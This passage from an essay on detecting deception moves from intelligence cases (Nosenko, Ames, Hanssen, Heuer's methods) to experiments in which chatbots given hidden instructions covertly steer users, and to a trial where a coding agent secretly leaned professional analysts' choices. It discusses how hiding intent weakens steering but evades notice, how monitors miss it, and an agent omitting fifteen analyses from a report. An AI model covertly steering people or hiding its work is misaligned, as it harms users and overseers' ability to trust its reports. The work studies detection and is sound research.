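Only the question of whether he has told you everything is mainly a test of honesty. Begoum thinks the two most dangerous things he might hide are past work for another intelligence service and a secret second channel to his real employer. An officer can usually learn enough in one or two meetings to start checking files, following up leads and arranging a polygraph. The other questions are mainly about whether the operation would be useful, but the answers can also contradict a false story. If a spy says the other service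 trusts him, but it gives him only trivial tasks and poor equipment, he may be exaggerating, or that service may already doubt him.

If a candidate gives a bad answer to one or two of the questions, Begoum would demand more in return rather than reject the candidate. He also advises continual testing, including later polygraphs, document examination, surveillance and rereading the whole file. He is more willing to take a risk on a doubtful candidate if another operation can provide an independent view of the case.

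He gives no figures for how often these checks fail. A well-prepared false volunteer can pass many of them, because his employer can supply real documents and true leads. The volunteer can also limit the questions he has to answer, as Zhomov did.

### Marked information and staged approaches

A service can also test people by giving each suspect a slightly different version of a document and seeing which version leaks. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending staff copies of an email that looked identical but had different patterns of one or two spaces after each sentence. Ten such gaps can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, recipients. The method fails if the leaker retypes or paraphrases the text, or compares copies with a colleague.

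A mark can also be physical. In *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987), the CIA officer Richards Heuer recounts a case described by Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected to the United States. A maid working for an American diplomat in Moscow treated his clothes with a special powder, which marked letters he posted for the CIA. A sensor in the Soviet postal system picked out three of them, which led the KGB to Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was spying for the CIA.

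A service can also plant false information in a channel and watch how the opponent reacts. In May 1942, American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway Island. They had Midway report by radio that it was short of fresh water, and soon intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Begoum recommends using double agents in a similar way, with another operation in place to observe the reaction.

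The absence of a reaction is harder to interpret. The CIA's Soviet agents began to disappear after one of its own officers, Aldrich Ames, betrayed them. Not yet knowing the source of the leak, the CIA sent false messages claiming that particular Soviet officers were working for it, and waited to see whether the KGB would act against those officers. The KGB did nothing, which was some evidence that it was not reading the messages, but it could also have recognised the bait and left it alone.

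A staged approach tests a suspect by giving them a chance to betray. The FBI used one against Earl Pitts, one of its own agents, who had spied for the Soviet Union from 1987 to 1992. After his former Soviet contact identified him, FBI officers pretended to be Russians who wanted to renew the relationship. Over about 16 months he sold them secrets for $65,000, and he later pleaded guilty to espionage.

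The FBI tried something similar on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer whom it wrongly suspected of being a Russian spy. In November 1998 a man with a foreign accent came to his door, warned him that the authorities were about to arrest him, and gave him an escape plan. Kelley reported the visit, and he also passed a polygraph that the FBI had arranged under a pretext. Investigators took his calm as a sign that he was an exceptionally disciplined spy, and the CIA suspended him for more than a year. The investigators would also have thought him guilty if he had tried to escape, so the test could not have cleared him.

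No failure rates exist for marked information or staged approaches. Services seldom publish the attempts that produced nothing, and when a test doesn't expose a suspect, they often cannot tell whether he was innocent or careful. The successes also involved people whom investigators already had reason to suspect, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a service used the same test on every employee.

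### Five ways to judge a defector

At least six major CIA studies examined Nosenko and reached opposite conclusions about whether he was a genuine defector. He had first offered information in Geneva in June 1962. In January 1964 he returned and said he wanted to defect at once. He also said that he had been in charge of the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had killed President Kennedy two months earlier, and that the KGB had had nothing to do with Oswald or the killing. The KGB had good reason to want the Americans to hear this, so Nosenko could have been either a genuine defector who happened to have handled the file or a plant sent to tell them that story.

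Heuer sorted the arguments about Nosenko into five approaches.

| Approach | What the analyst asks | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Would the opponent have the reason and means to deceive us? | That deception is possible | People don't do everything they have reason to do |
| Anomalies | Does the story contradict itself or known facts? | That deception is likely, if honest sources rarely have such problems | Honest sources forget and exaggerate |
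| Litmus test | Does the story agree with something we know to be true? | Strong evidence of deception | The supposed truth may be wrong |
| Cost accounting | Has the source given away more than the opponent could hope to gain? | That deception is unlikely | The opponent may pay a very high price for a very important goal |
| Prediction | If this were deception, what would happen next? | Evidence for or against deception | Analysts must be willing to be proved wrong |

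The motive argument against Nosenko was reasonable at the time. The KGB had recently been caught running senior officers inside British and West German intelligence, and two important CIA sources in Soviet military intelligence had been arrested. Anatoliy Golitsyn, who had defected from the KGB in 1961, claimed that the KGB also had a senior agent in American intelligence and predicted that it would send false defectors to discredit him and protect that agent. Six months later Nosenko arrived with information on about ten of the same operations as Golitsyn, and with an explanation for Popov's arrest that did not involve a traitor in the CIA.

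Tennent Bagley, deputy head of the CIA's Soviet Bloc division, then wrote an 835-page report on the anomalies in Nosenko's story. Nosenko had lied about his rank. He had also given three different dates for joining the KGB, to hide that he had failed an exam in Marxism-Leninism. He didn't know about operations that a deputy section chief should have known about, but the Russian word he used for his job could mean an assistant rather than a deputy with full access. The CIA's records also contained errors. Nosenko had described a soldier who repaired code machines, but the soldier appeared in the transcript as a mechanic, and when Nosenko corrected this, his interrogators accused him of changing his story.

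The number of anomalies mattered less than how much better one explanation accounted for them than the other. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

odds of control after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if controlled / chance of the evidence if genuine).

If controlled and genuine defectors are equally likely to muddle their dates, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even 835 pages of such evidence wouldn't change the odds. Some of the anomalies were arguably evidence that the defector was genuine, since the KGB would surely have taught a false one the date he was supposed to have joined.

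Bagley and his colleagues' mistake about Nosenko led them to misjudge other people too. Once they were sure he was false, they distrusted anyone who supported his story, and eventually condemned about a dozen sources. Yuriy Loginov, a Soviet spy who had volunteered to work for the CIA, had supplied a genuine top-secret KGB manual, but his critics dismissed it as something the KGB was willing to give up to make him believable.

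Bruce Solie, a CIA security officer, reached the opposite verdict on Nosenko by weighing the value of what he revealed. Solie questioned him in a friendly way for nine months and concentrated on what he knew. Nosenko provided leads to about 238 Americans and 200 other foreigners in whom the KGB had taken an interest. His information also helped the Americans find 52 microphones in their Moscow embassy, 47 of them still working. Solie thought the KGB would not have given all this away, and in 1968 he concluded that Nosenko was genuine.

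Nosenko's critics had also considered the value of his information, but by a standard that no report could meet. They said that he gave nothing away by repeating operations another defector had already reported, and that his reports of any other operations could not be confirmed.

None of the studies explicitly used prediction to detect deception. The theory that Nosenko was part of a plot implied that he would confess, that investigators would find the traitor he was protecting, and that his leads would prove worthless. He never confessed, investigators found no such traitor, and several of his leads exposed valuable KGB agents. Bagley and his allies explained away these failures because they had never said in advance what would change their minds.

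Heuer believed the plot theory in 1965 but later abandoned it, partly because its predictions failed. Newer KGB sources also reported that Nosenko's defection had alarmed the KGB. The CIA accepted Nosenko as genuine, though Bagley never did. Heuer admitted that Nosenko's account of Oswald remained hard to explain. The strongest argument for Nosenko was how much the KGB would have had to sacrifice through all the supposedly false sources combined. Neither side made this argument in the official studies, because both had agreed to judge his case on its own.

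### What the false alarms cost

The CIA confined Nosenko for more than three years without trial, part of the time in a specially built cell. Its interrogators tried to break him. Heuer says they subjected him to physical hardship and psychological intimidation, but not physical abuse. They also used the polygraph to pressure him, which made the results useless as evidence. Once they decided he was guilty, they largely stopped trying to learn what he knew about the KGB.

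Loginov fared worse. The CIA arranged for South Africa to arrest him, and after he had spent six months in solitary confinement, the CIA interrogated him for more than three months. He kept to his story. In July 1969 the CIA encouraged South Africa to hand him over in a prisoner exchange. He begged not to go and resisted for four hours at the exchange point. Heuer reported that the Soviets may have executed him.

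The search for the supposed traitor also damaged the careers of several innocent CIA officers, particularly those with Slavic backgrounds and long experience with the Soviets. Suspicion eventually fell on the head of the Soviet division, the CIA's director, and even Angleton, the theory's most determined supporter. Officers became reluctant to recruit Soviet officials because they feared a traitor would betray them. According to the CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, Heuer considered retiring in 1975 because he feared that his dissenting position on Nosenko would prevent his promotion.

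The reaction after Angleton left in December 1974 also affected the search for real traitors. In an introduction to Heuer's article, an editor says that clearing Nosenko contributed to years of reluctance to suspect even Ames. *CIA chief called too lenient in Ames case* (Deseret News, 1994) reports that Ames sold secrets for more than eight years, even though colleagues often mentioned him as a suspect.

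These two periods resemble the polygraph's two thresholds. Under Angleton, the CIA flagged so many people that most of them were innocent, and afterwards it flagged so few that it missed Ames. Making people more or less suspicious does not by itself make them better at telling the guilty from the innocent. Bond and DePaulo found the same trade-off in experiments. Groups that recognised more lies tended to mistake more truths for lies, and the groups differed mainly in suspicion, not skill.

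### Do structured methods help?

Heuer's best-known remedy is *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH). The analyst makes a table with every plausible explanation across the top and every piece of evidence down the side, marks whether each piece fits each explanation, and sets aside evidence that fits them all equally well. The analyst then looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the most evidence for it, and checks how much the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items.

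This could have helped the cooperative's reviewer. The code ran and the numbers matched, but both would have been true whether the agent chose its analysis for good reasons or because of the result it produced. In an ACH table, those facts would not have favored either explanation.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has had mixed results in controlled tests. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008), 24 people investigated an explosion on an American battleship. ACH reduced their tendency to favour their initial explanation, but only among those without professional experience of analysis. Whitesmith (2019) tested a version that the British government taught to its analysts and found that it did not significantly reduce either this bias or the effect of the order in which the evidence arrived.

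In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 intelligence analysts statistics about four fictional tribes and asked how likely it was that a particular person belonged to each. The analysts who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used their own methods. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, and then averaging across analysts, cut the error by 61%. In a related study of how the analysts reasoned, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that those trained in ACH didn't follow all of its steps.

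None of these experiments included an opponent who was deliberately supplying false evidence. ACH may be weakest against such an opponent, because a sufficiently elaborate deception can explain almost anything. An analyst who suspects deception can interpret a source's true reports as an attempt to build credibility and his mistakes as slips in the deception. No evidence then contradicts the deception theory, so the rule of choosing the explanation with the fewest contradictions would favour it. To avoid this, the analyst would have to describe a particular deception and say what evidence would rule it out.

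ACH also cannot evaluate an explanation that nobody lists. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, describes an experiment in which Fischhoff and colleagues gave people a diagram of the ways a system could fail, with branches missing from some copies. The gaps should have been easy to notice, but people largely overlooked them, and their judgments suffered. The other fifteen analyses were missing from the cooperative's report in the same way.

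### When alertness helps the deceiver

Barton Whaley studied 68 cases of military surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Heuer reports that deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone attempted it, and that in 79% of the cases the deceiver exploited what the victim already believed. In every case the victim had received some warning.

In ten of Whaley's cases, the enemy obtained military plans before an attack. Five of the plans were fake and five were genuine. The enemy believed all five fakes and dismissed four of the genuine plans as fake, a detection rate of zero and a false-alarm rate of 80%. If the enemy had rejected four of the ten plans at random, the chance that all four would have been genuine is 5/210, or about 2%.

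These figures probably exaggerate how badly armies judge such plans. A commander who believes a genuine captured plan and prepares for the attack is usually not surprised, so the case is less likely to enter a study of surprise. Deceptions that the enemy quickly sees through may also leave few records. Still, it makes sense that the fakes were more convincing, because their designers could match them to the enemy's expectations, while planners could make a real attack as surprising as they wanted.

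This leads to Heuer's paradox, which is that being more alert to deception can make somebody easier to deceive. An analyst who is warned that some of the evidence may be false trusts all of it less and relies more on their existing beliefs. If the deceiver has been reinforcing those beliefs, the evidence the analyst rejects will tend to be the true evidence that contradicts them.

For example, a German analyst in 1944 might think there is an 80% chance that the Allies will land near Calais and a 20% chance that they will land in Normandy. The analyst then receives a true report that the target is Normandy. If the analyst thinks such a report is six times as likely when the target is Normandy as when it is Calais, the odds of Normandy rise from 1:4 to 6:4, a 60% chance. A warning about Allied deception might make the analyst think the report is only twice as likely. The odds then rise to 2:4,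 a 33% chance, and the analyst still expects Calais.

Alertness to deception can help when it leads to a specific check, or when the analyst had never considered deception before. It can also help when the deceiver is trying to change the analyst's mind, because the false evidence is then what looks out of place. It does the most harm when it is only a general suspicion. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that the Egyptian president's announced visit to Jerusalem was probably a cover for an attack. The visit went ahead and led to a peace treaty.

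Discovering a deception may not undo its effects. Heuer describes experiments in which experimenters gave people false feedback about how well they had done on a task. People's impressions of their own ability persisted even after the experimenters explained that they had made the feedback up. A handler who learns that a source is controlled may therefore keep beliefs that came from the source's reports. During the Second World War, the British tried to discredit one of the German agents they controlled, to make the others look better, but the Germans went on trusting him.

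### What exposed Ames, Montes and Hanssen

Investigators caught the best-known American spies of this period mainly through records and information from the other side. In 1989, a colleague reported that Ames seemed much richer than before. Ames had paid $540,000 in cash for a house and said the money came from his wife's family in Colombia. The CIA was slow to check this story.

In 1992 the CIA officer Sandra Grimes compared a chronology of Ames's activities with his bank records. Three times in 1985 he had deposited thousands of dollars on the day he met a Soviet diplomat or within a few days of it. The CIA had approved the meetings, and a deposit alone could have had an innocent explanation. The evidence was a pattern that no single record showed, as it was in Leo Marks's inference from the Dutch agents' faultless coding.

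The FBI began a full investigation of Ames in 1993. WETA's *DC's Spy Mailboxes* (2024) describes agents searching his rubbish, tapping his phone and following his car in a light aircraft. The rubbish contained a torn note about a meeting with the Russians in Bogotá. The FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994, shortly before he was due to travel to Moscow.

The DIA investigator Scott Carmichael interviewed Montes in 1996 because a colleague suspected her, but he found too little to pursue. Four years later he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in the US government. The FBI knew only a few facts about the agent, including a trip to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Carmichael searched the DIA's travel records and recognised Montes's name. The FBI secretly searched her flat, found evidence of her contacts with Cuba on a laptop, and arrested her in September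 2001. She had been spying for about 16 years.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1979. The FBI never gave him a polygraph while he was spying. In 1990 his brother-in-law, who also worked for the FBI, reported that Hanssen's family had found a large amount of unexplained cash, but the bureau did not investigate. When the FBI later realized there was still a traitor, it focused on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer. A 2003 review by the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the FBI should have questioned its suspicion of Kelley much sooner.

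In 2000 the FBI paid a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million for material from the KGB's file on the spy, which did not name him. The material included a recording of a 1986 telephone call. The investigators expected to hear Kelley, but one of them recognised Hanssen's voice. The file also came with a plastic bag that the spy had used to wrap documents, and the FBI found Hanssen's fingerprints on it. The FBI put him under surveillance and arrested him in February 2001 as he left a package for the Russians in a Virginia park.

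## Do people notice when an AI adviser steers them?

Researchers can use experiments to count deceptions that case histories miss. Several groups have recently run such experiments on ordinary people taking advice from chatbots. Most participants didn't notice the steering, and many who had been warned about it still followed the advice.

### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so people choosing freely would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The researchers could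 compare participants' choices with that baseline, which a single shopper cannot do.

Instructing the chatbot to persuade people had a large effect, while placing sponsored books at the top of the search page or first in the chatbot's list had little. In one version of the persuading chatbot, the researchers warned shoppers about the promotion and labelled the books "Sponsored". In another, they told the model to hide what it was doing.

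| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

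The detection score combines the answers to two questions. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion, and those who had then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. A participant's score is the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero if the participant reported no bias. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and 80.1% of the books they picked out were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the score of 17.9%, which is therefore lower than the share of people who noticed bias. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% reported bias, and 68.0% of the books they picked out were sponsored.

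So most people failed because they never suspected anything. Those who did suspect something could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting.

The experiment cannot give a true false-alarm rate because every group saw some kind of promotion. The nearest substitute is the rate at which people reported bias when the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. People in that group who reported bias were right about 37.6% of the books they picked out, so the group's score of 3.6% implies that roughly 10% of the group reported bias. The share was 22% with open persuasion and 15% with hidden persuasion. A shopper's suspicion was therefore some evidence of persuasion, but weak evidence when the chatbot hid its intent.

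### Hiding makes steering weaker

Telling the chatbot to hide its intent also made it less persuasive. Compared with the chatbot that didn't try to persuade, the open persuader raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points and the hidden one by 14, or about 60% less influence. Noticing fell by a similar proportion, from about 12 points above the baseline of roughly 10% to about 5 points above it.

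The chat transcripts suggest why. When the chatbot didn't have to hide its intent, it described almost every sponsored book in superlatives and wrote 67 more words about it than about other books. It related sponsored books to the reader's tastes far more often, and it attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly, giving little reason for interest. When it had to hide its intent, the difference in length fell to 29 words and most of the flat descriptions disappeared. Measured differences in wording statistically accounted for over 90% of the gap in persuasion between the two versions.

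Warnings about other books and flat descriptions of them best predicted that a shopper would choose a sponsored book. Praise didn't predict it, but the chatbot praised nearly every sponsored book, so there was little variation to estimate its effect from. These are correlations, because the chatbot chose its words in response to each shopper. A shopper who was already wavering might have prompted different wording and also been easier to persuade.

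A system may therefore have to give up some persuasiveness to stay hidden. If so, even a mediocre check could protect an overseer by forcing the system to be subtle. But the hidden chatbot still swayed about 14 shoppers in 100, while causing only about 5 more in 100 to report bias. The models were also told only in general terms to be subtle. A system that learned from thousands of conversations which omissions people overlook might lose much less influence by hiding. Salvi and colleagues point out that a real advertiser could also match products to each customer, whereas the sponsored books in their study were chosen at random.

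The trade-off also depends on what the person can see. The shoppers saw the alternatives, so the chatbot had to make them look worse. The cooperative's agent could leave out fifteen analyses without saying anything suspicious about them.

### Worse choices and satisfied users

A randomly sponsored book may be as good as any other, so the bookshop experiment can't show that people chose badly. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, used decisions with one designated best option and three worse ones. They gave 233 people three imaginary situations each, either about money, such as buying a fitness tracker, or about emotions, such as a fight with a close friend. In the financial situations, the worse options included a product that didn't exist and one that tied the buyer to a subscription.

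Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. One assistant tried to help them, while another secretly promoted a worse option. A third did the same and also had a list of established psychological tactics. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that, in the version of the study published by the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, the hidden aims raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five- to eightfold.

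In the 2025 preprint, people moved to a worse option in about 60% of financial decisions with either steering assistant. With the honest assistant, the preprint gives the rate as 28% in one place and 36% in another. In emotional decisions, the rates were about 42% with the steering assistants and 13% with the honest one. Some people evidently moved to a worse option even after honest advice, so steering did not cause all of the bad moves.

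The list of tactics did not significantly increase the share of bad moves, although it shifted people's ratings somewhat further in financial decisions. It may also have made the assistant's hidden aim easier to notice. The researchers never asked about hidden motives, but some participants mentioned them in their feedback. In financial decisions, nobody with the honest assistant did so, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only a hidden aim and 29% of those whose assistant also had the tactics. Each group had about 40 people, so the last two figures represent about five and eleven people. In emotional decisions, the three figures were 2.5%, 8% and 10%, and these differences could be due to chance. The figures probably understate how many people were suspicious, since participants had to raise the matter themselves.

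Most people found the assistants that steered them helpful. In financial decisions, 87% called the assistant helpful when it had a simple hidden aim and 79% when it also had tactics, compared with 97.5% when it was honest. Sabour and colleagues take these ratings to mean that participants were largely unaware of the steering. That goes a little too far, because people can find a salesman helpful while knowing that he is biased.

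The ratings are better evidence that complaints are a poor way to detect steering. If a company investigated whenever a user didn't rate its assistant as helpful, then in emotional decisions it would flag about 14% of the people steered by the simpler assistant and 13% of the people who had talked to the honest one.

### Counting manipulative phrases

If users don't notice steering, a developer might look for manipulative language in the transcripts. Akbulut and colleagues tested how well such language predicts influence in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with a Gemini model that had a hidden goal. The researchers told one version to use particular manipulative techniques, and told another version with the same kind of goal not to deceive people or invent information.

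A control group instead read information cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison measured what a conversation added to one-sided information. Participants then gave their final opinion and decided whether to act on it, for example by committing money. The researchers found that the model could change beliefs and behaviour, but the frequency of its manipulative cues did not consistently predict the size of the change. The results also varied between topics and countries, so a system that fails to influence Americans about health could still influence Indians about finance.

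The bookshop experiment suggests one reason why counting cues works badly. A short description of a book and a caveat about its pace are normal things for an adviser to write. They steer the shopper because the chatbot uses them only for unsponsored books, and a monitor that scores each sentence separately could miss that pattern.

The weak relationship doesn't show that manipulative language is harmless, though. Akbulut and colleagues counted any change of mind as influence, including changes that followed good arguments. Google DeepMind (2026), whose researchers ran the studies, also cautions that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it. Even so, a developer who trains a model to stop flattering and pressuring people should measure separately whether the model steers them.

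### Labels and general warnings

An obvious remedy is to tell people that the adviser has an interest in what they choose. In the bookshop experiment, the warning and "Sponsored" labels did this, which made the test closer to one of open persuasion than of steering. They roughly doubled the detection score, but sponsored choices fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%. That fall was not statistically significant, so the benefit may have been small or absent.

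The detection score reached only 35.1%, even though each promoted book had a sponsorship label beside it. Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers read the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it with how the chatbot was arguing. Sometimes the chatbot even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) found that a chatbot influenced people's investment choices just as strongly when they knew it came from a bank with an interest in what they chose. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was always better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but less effectively.

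Warnings have also failed to protect people from biased writing assistants. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about political and social questions. An assistant offered to complete their sentences with text that favoured one side. The writers' own attitudes moved towards that side, and most of them noticed neither the bias nor its effect. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

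A general warning is hard to act on. A shopper who knows that the chatbot favours certain books still has to work out which of its remarks to ignore, and what they would have thought of the other books if it had described them fairly.

### Warnings during the conversation

More specific warnings have worked better. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that reads a chatbot's replies and appears on screen as an animated dog. When it detects manipulation, the dog barks, names the suspected type and asks the user to reconsider.

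The researchers had 150 people use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies contained a scripted manipulation, such as flattery, a false claim to human experience or a lopsided comparison of two hotels. Participants could flag any reply that seemed manipulative. Some received a briefing beforehand, with or without an exercise in which they wrote a manipulative message themselves. Others saw warnings during the conversation, either ones they could dismiss or ones they had to answer in writing.

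| Help | Manipulative replies flagged | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that users had to answer | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Four in five participants flagged nothing, and no kind of help significantly increased flagging. Only the dismissable warning significantly reduced how often people followed the steered suggestions. For example, half of the people without help chose the hotel with the lower rating and higher price, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissable warnings.

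These people seem to have resisted the steering without being any better at recognising it. They may have seen no point in flagging a reply when the dog had already barked at it, but that wouldn't explain why they also reported no greater awareness of manipulation in a survey afterwards. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the compulsory written answer to help most, but it did not. With only 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed smaller benefits from the other kinds of help.

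It is also unclear how much of the improvement was resistance to manipulation. Users could accept or decline most of the steered suggestions, and the researchers had no comparison group that used an honest chatbot, so the barking dog might have made people more reluctant to accept any suggestion, good or bad. This objection applies less to the hotel result because the promoted hotel was worse on both rating and price.

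The monitor was useful but imprecise. In the group with dismissable warnings, it caught about 87% of the scripted manipulations and raised false alarms on about 23% of the other replies. About two alerts in three were correct, but only because the researchers had put manipulation in more than a third of the replies. If only one reply in 28 were manipulative, about one alert in eight would be correct. Users who saw seven false alarms for every correct one would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

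A larger experiment found a stronger effect with more detailed warnings. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that secretly promoted a harmful belief. It might nudge someone asking about their savings towards high-risk decisions. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags under its replies naming the type of pressure it was using. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase and explained how it might influence the reader and what hidden aim it might serve.

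Without the disclosures, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale. With them, beliefs moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. People who saw the disclosures also rated the advice as more biased and trusted the chatbot's intentions less. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their opinions, so growing confidence did not show that someone had escaped the influence.

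The 78% figure comes from almost ideal conditions. Before each reply, the chatbot recorded the tactic and aim it planned, and the disclosures drew on that plan. A monitor in ordinary use would have to infer both from the text. The researchers tried this with another AI model, but its labels hardly agreed with those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. *AI Watchdog*'s task was easier because its chatbot followed instructions to produce recognisable manipulations in particular replies.

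The experiment also didn't include warnings for people talking to an honest chatbot, so it doesn't show whether false warnings would make them reject good advice. Participants warned that a chatbot is manipulating them may also guess that the researchers expect them to resist, and so report changing their minds less than they did.

### Recognising steering and still following it

Even with accurate disclosures on screen, people challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages. They disputed its claims about six times as often, and in 40.5% of messages they showed no resistance. People who resisted more tended to change their beliefs less, but they may have been harder to persuade from the start.

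Other studies have also found that noticing manipulation does not always protect people from it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Werner and colleagues (2024) in which people who realised that an assistant was steering their purchases often still chose the product it promoted. They also cite five studies with 7,286 people, in which training helped participants recognise emotional manipulation but helped them tell true claims from false ones only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, people flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience more often than any other manipulation, but still followed 73% of the suggestions that accompanied those claims.

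Learning about the steering afterwards also changes few decisions. After the bookshop experiment, shoppers could keep their book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then told them which books the system had promoted and let them choose again. In the groups with a persuading chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had genuinely convinced shoppers. That is probably true of some, but others may have found their book acceptable and seen no reason to give it up when they learned it was sponsored.

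An overseer can't always use that excuse, because approving the wrong analysis may have consequences that choosing the wrong novel doesn't. But an overseer who learns of the push still has to work out how much to discount the advice. The dismissable warning may have helped people choose a hotel because the better one was easy to find once they looked again.

### Small stakes and short conversations

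Many of the people in these experiments had little reason to choose carefully. The bookshop shoppers earned $2 for about 11 minutes' work. Roughly two-thirds of them preferred an extra dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so they can't have cared much about which book they picked. The Paris trip was imaginary, so nobody had to stay in the worse hotel.

Low stakes probably explain some of the failure to notice, but not all of it. Participants in the investment experiment earned more when they chose better (University of Bayreuth, 2026). One provider was cheaper at every contribution level, so they could have worked out the right answer, although it wasn't immediately obvious. The chatbot that promoted the worse fund still misled many of them.

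The conversations were also short, and most participants used the adviser only once. Regular users might learn from bad results, or they might come to trust an adviser that is usually right. Sabour and colleagues found that people made slightly more harmful shifts in emotional decisions as they went through the three situations, but this could have been chance.

Outside evidence exposed most of the controlled sources in intelligence history, but some participants in these experiments lacked it. Salvi and colleagues asked shoppers not to look up the books elsewhere, so the study's detection score measures how well people can spot promotion from the conversation alone. Outside evidence is also of little use to people who have no reason to look at it. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, people could check the two hotels' real listings, and half of those without help still chose the worse one.

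Perhaps the most important difference is that nobody had asked these people to check the adviser's work. A shopper goes to a chatbot for a recommendation, while an overseer is supposed to look for faults and may be held responsible for missing them. The professional analysts in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues are closer to overseers, because they had to deliver a recommendation based on an agent's work.

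## Do experts and evaluators notice when they review an AI's work?

In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, professional analysts used an AI agent to work on the farming cooperative's problem. Anthropic, which makes the agent, published the results on 27 October 2026.

### Fifty analysts and a coin

The researchers recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what difference something made. Each acted as lead analyst for a fictional cooperative whose farms had decided for themselves whether to use the advisory service. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, adds that the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4%. The analysts had to submit an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation to extend the service to every farm or end it.

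The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, a coding agent running the model Claude Opus 4.8. For each analyst, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each of the four analytical choices, and another decided which recommendation it would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to promote its side honestly, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial. The agent could not falsify data and was supposed to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its side.

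The analysts, like the estate agents who saw only one listing price, couldn't compare their choices with the ones they would have made under a different influence. The researchers could make that comparison across the group, because coin flips had given about half the analysts an agent that favoured crop per hectare and the rest one that favoured crop per dollar. On average, the two halves should have had the same training, habits and opinions. If crop per hectare was much more popular in the half whose agent favoured it, the agent's lean must have caused the difference.

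Over the four analytical choices, the analysts picked the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. That is more than the share of choices the agent changed, because an analyst who ignored it completely would still agree with a coin flip half the time. Suppose a share *f* of choices follow the lean whichever way it points, and the rest ignore it. The rate of agreement is then

*f* + (1 − *f*)/2.

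Setting this to 86% gives *f* = 72%. If hardly anyone did the opposite of what the agent advised, the coin determined about seven in ten choices, though even the researchers cannot tell which ones.

Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated four preregistered effects. The p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the lean had no effect.

| What the agent's lean might change | Effect, in percentage points | p-value |
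|---|---|---|
| The option chosen, over the four analytical choices | 72 | below 0.001 |
| Switching sides after taking one | 53 | below 0.001 |
| The policy recommended | 17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicted with one's own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |

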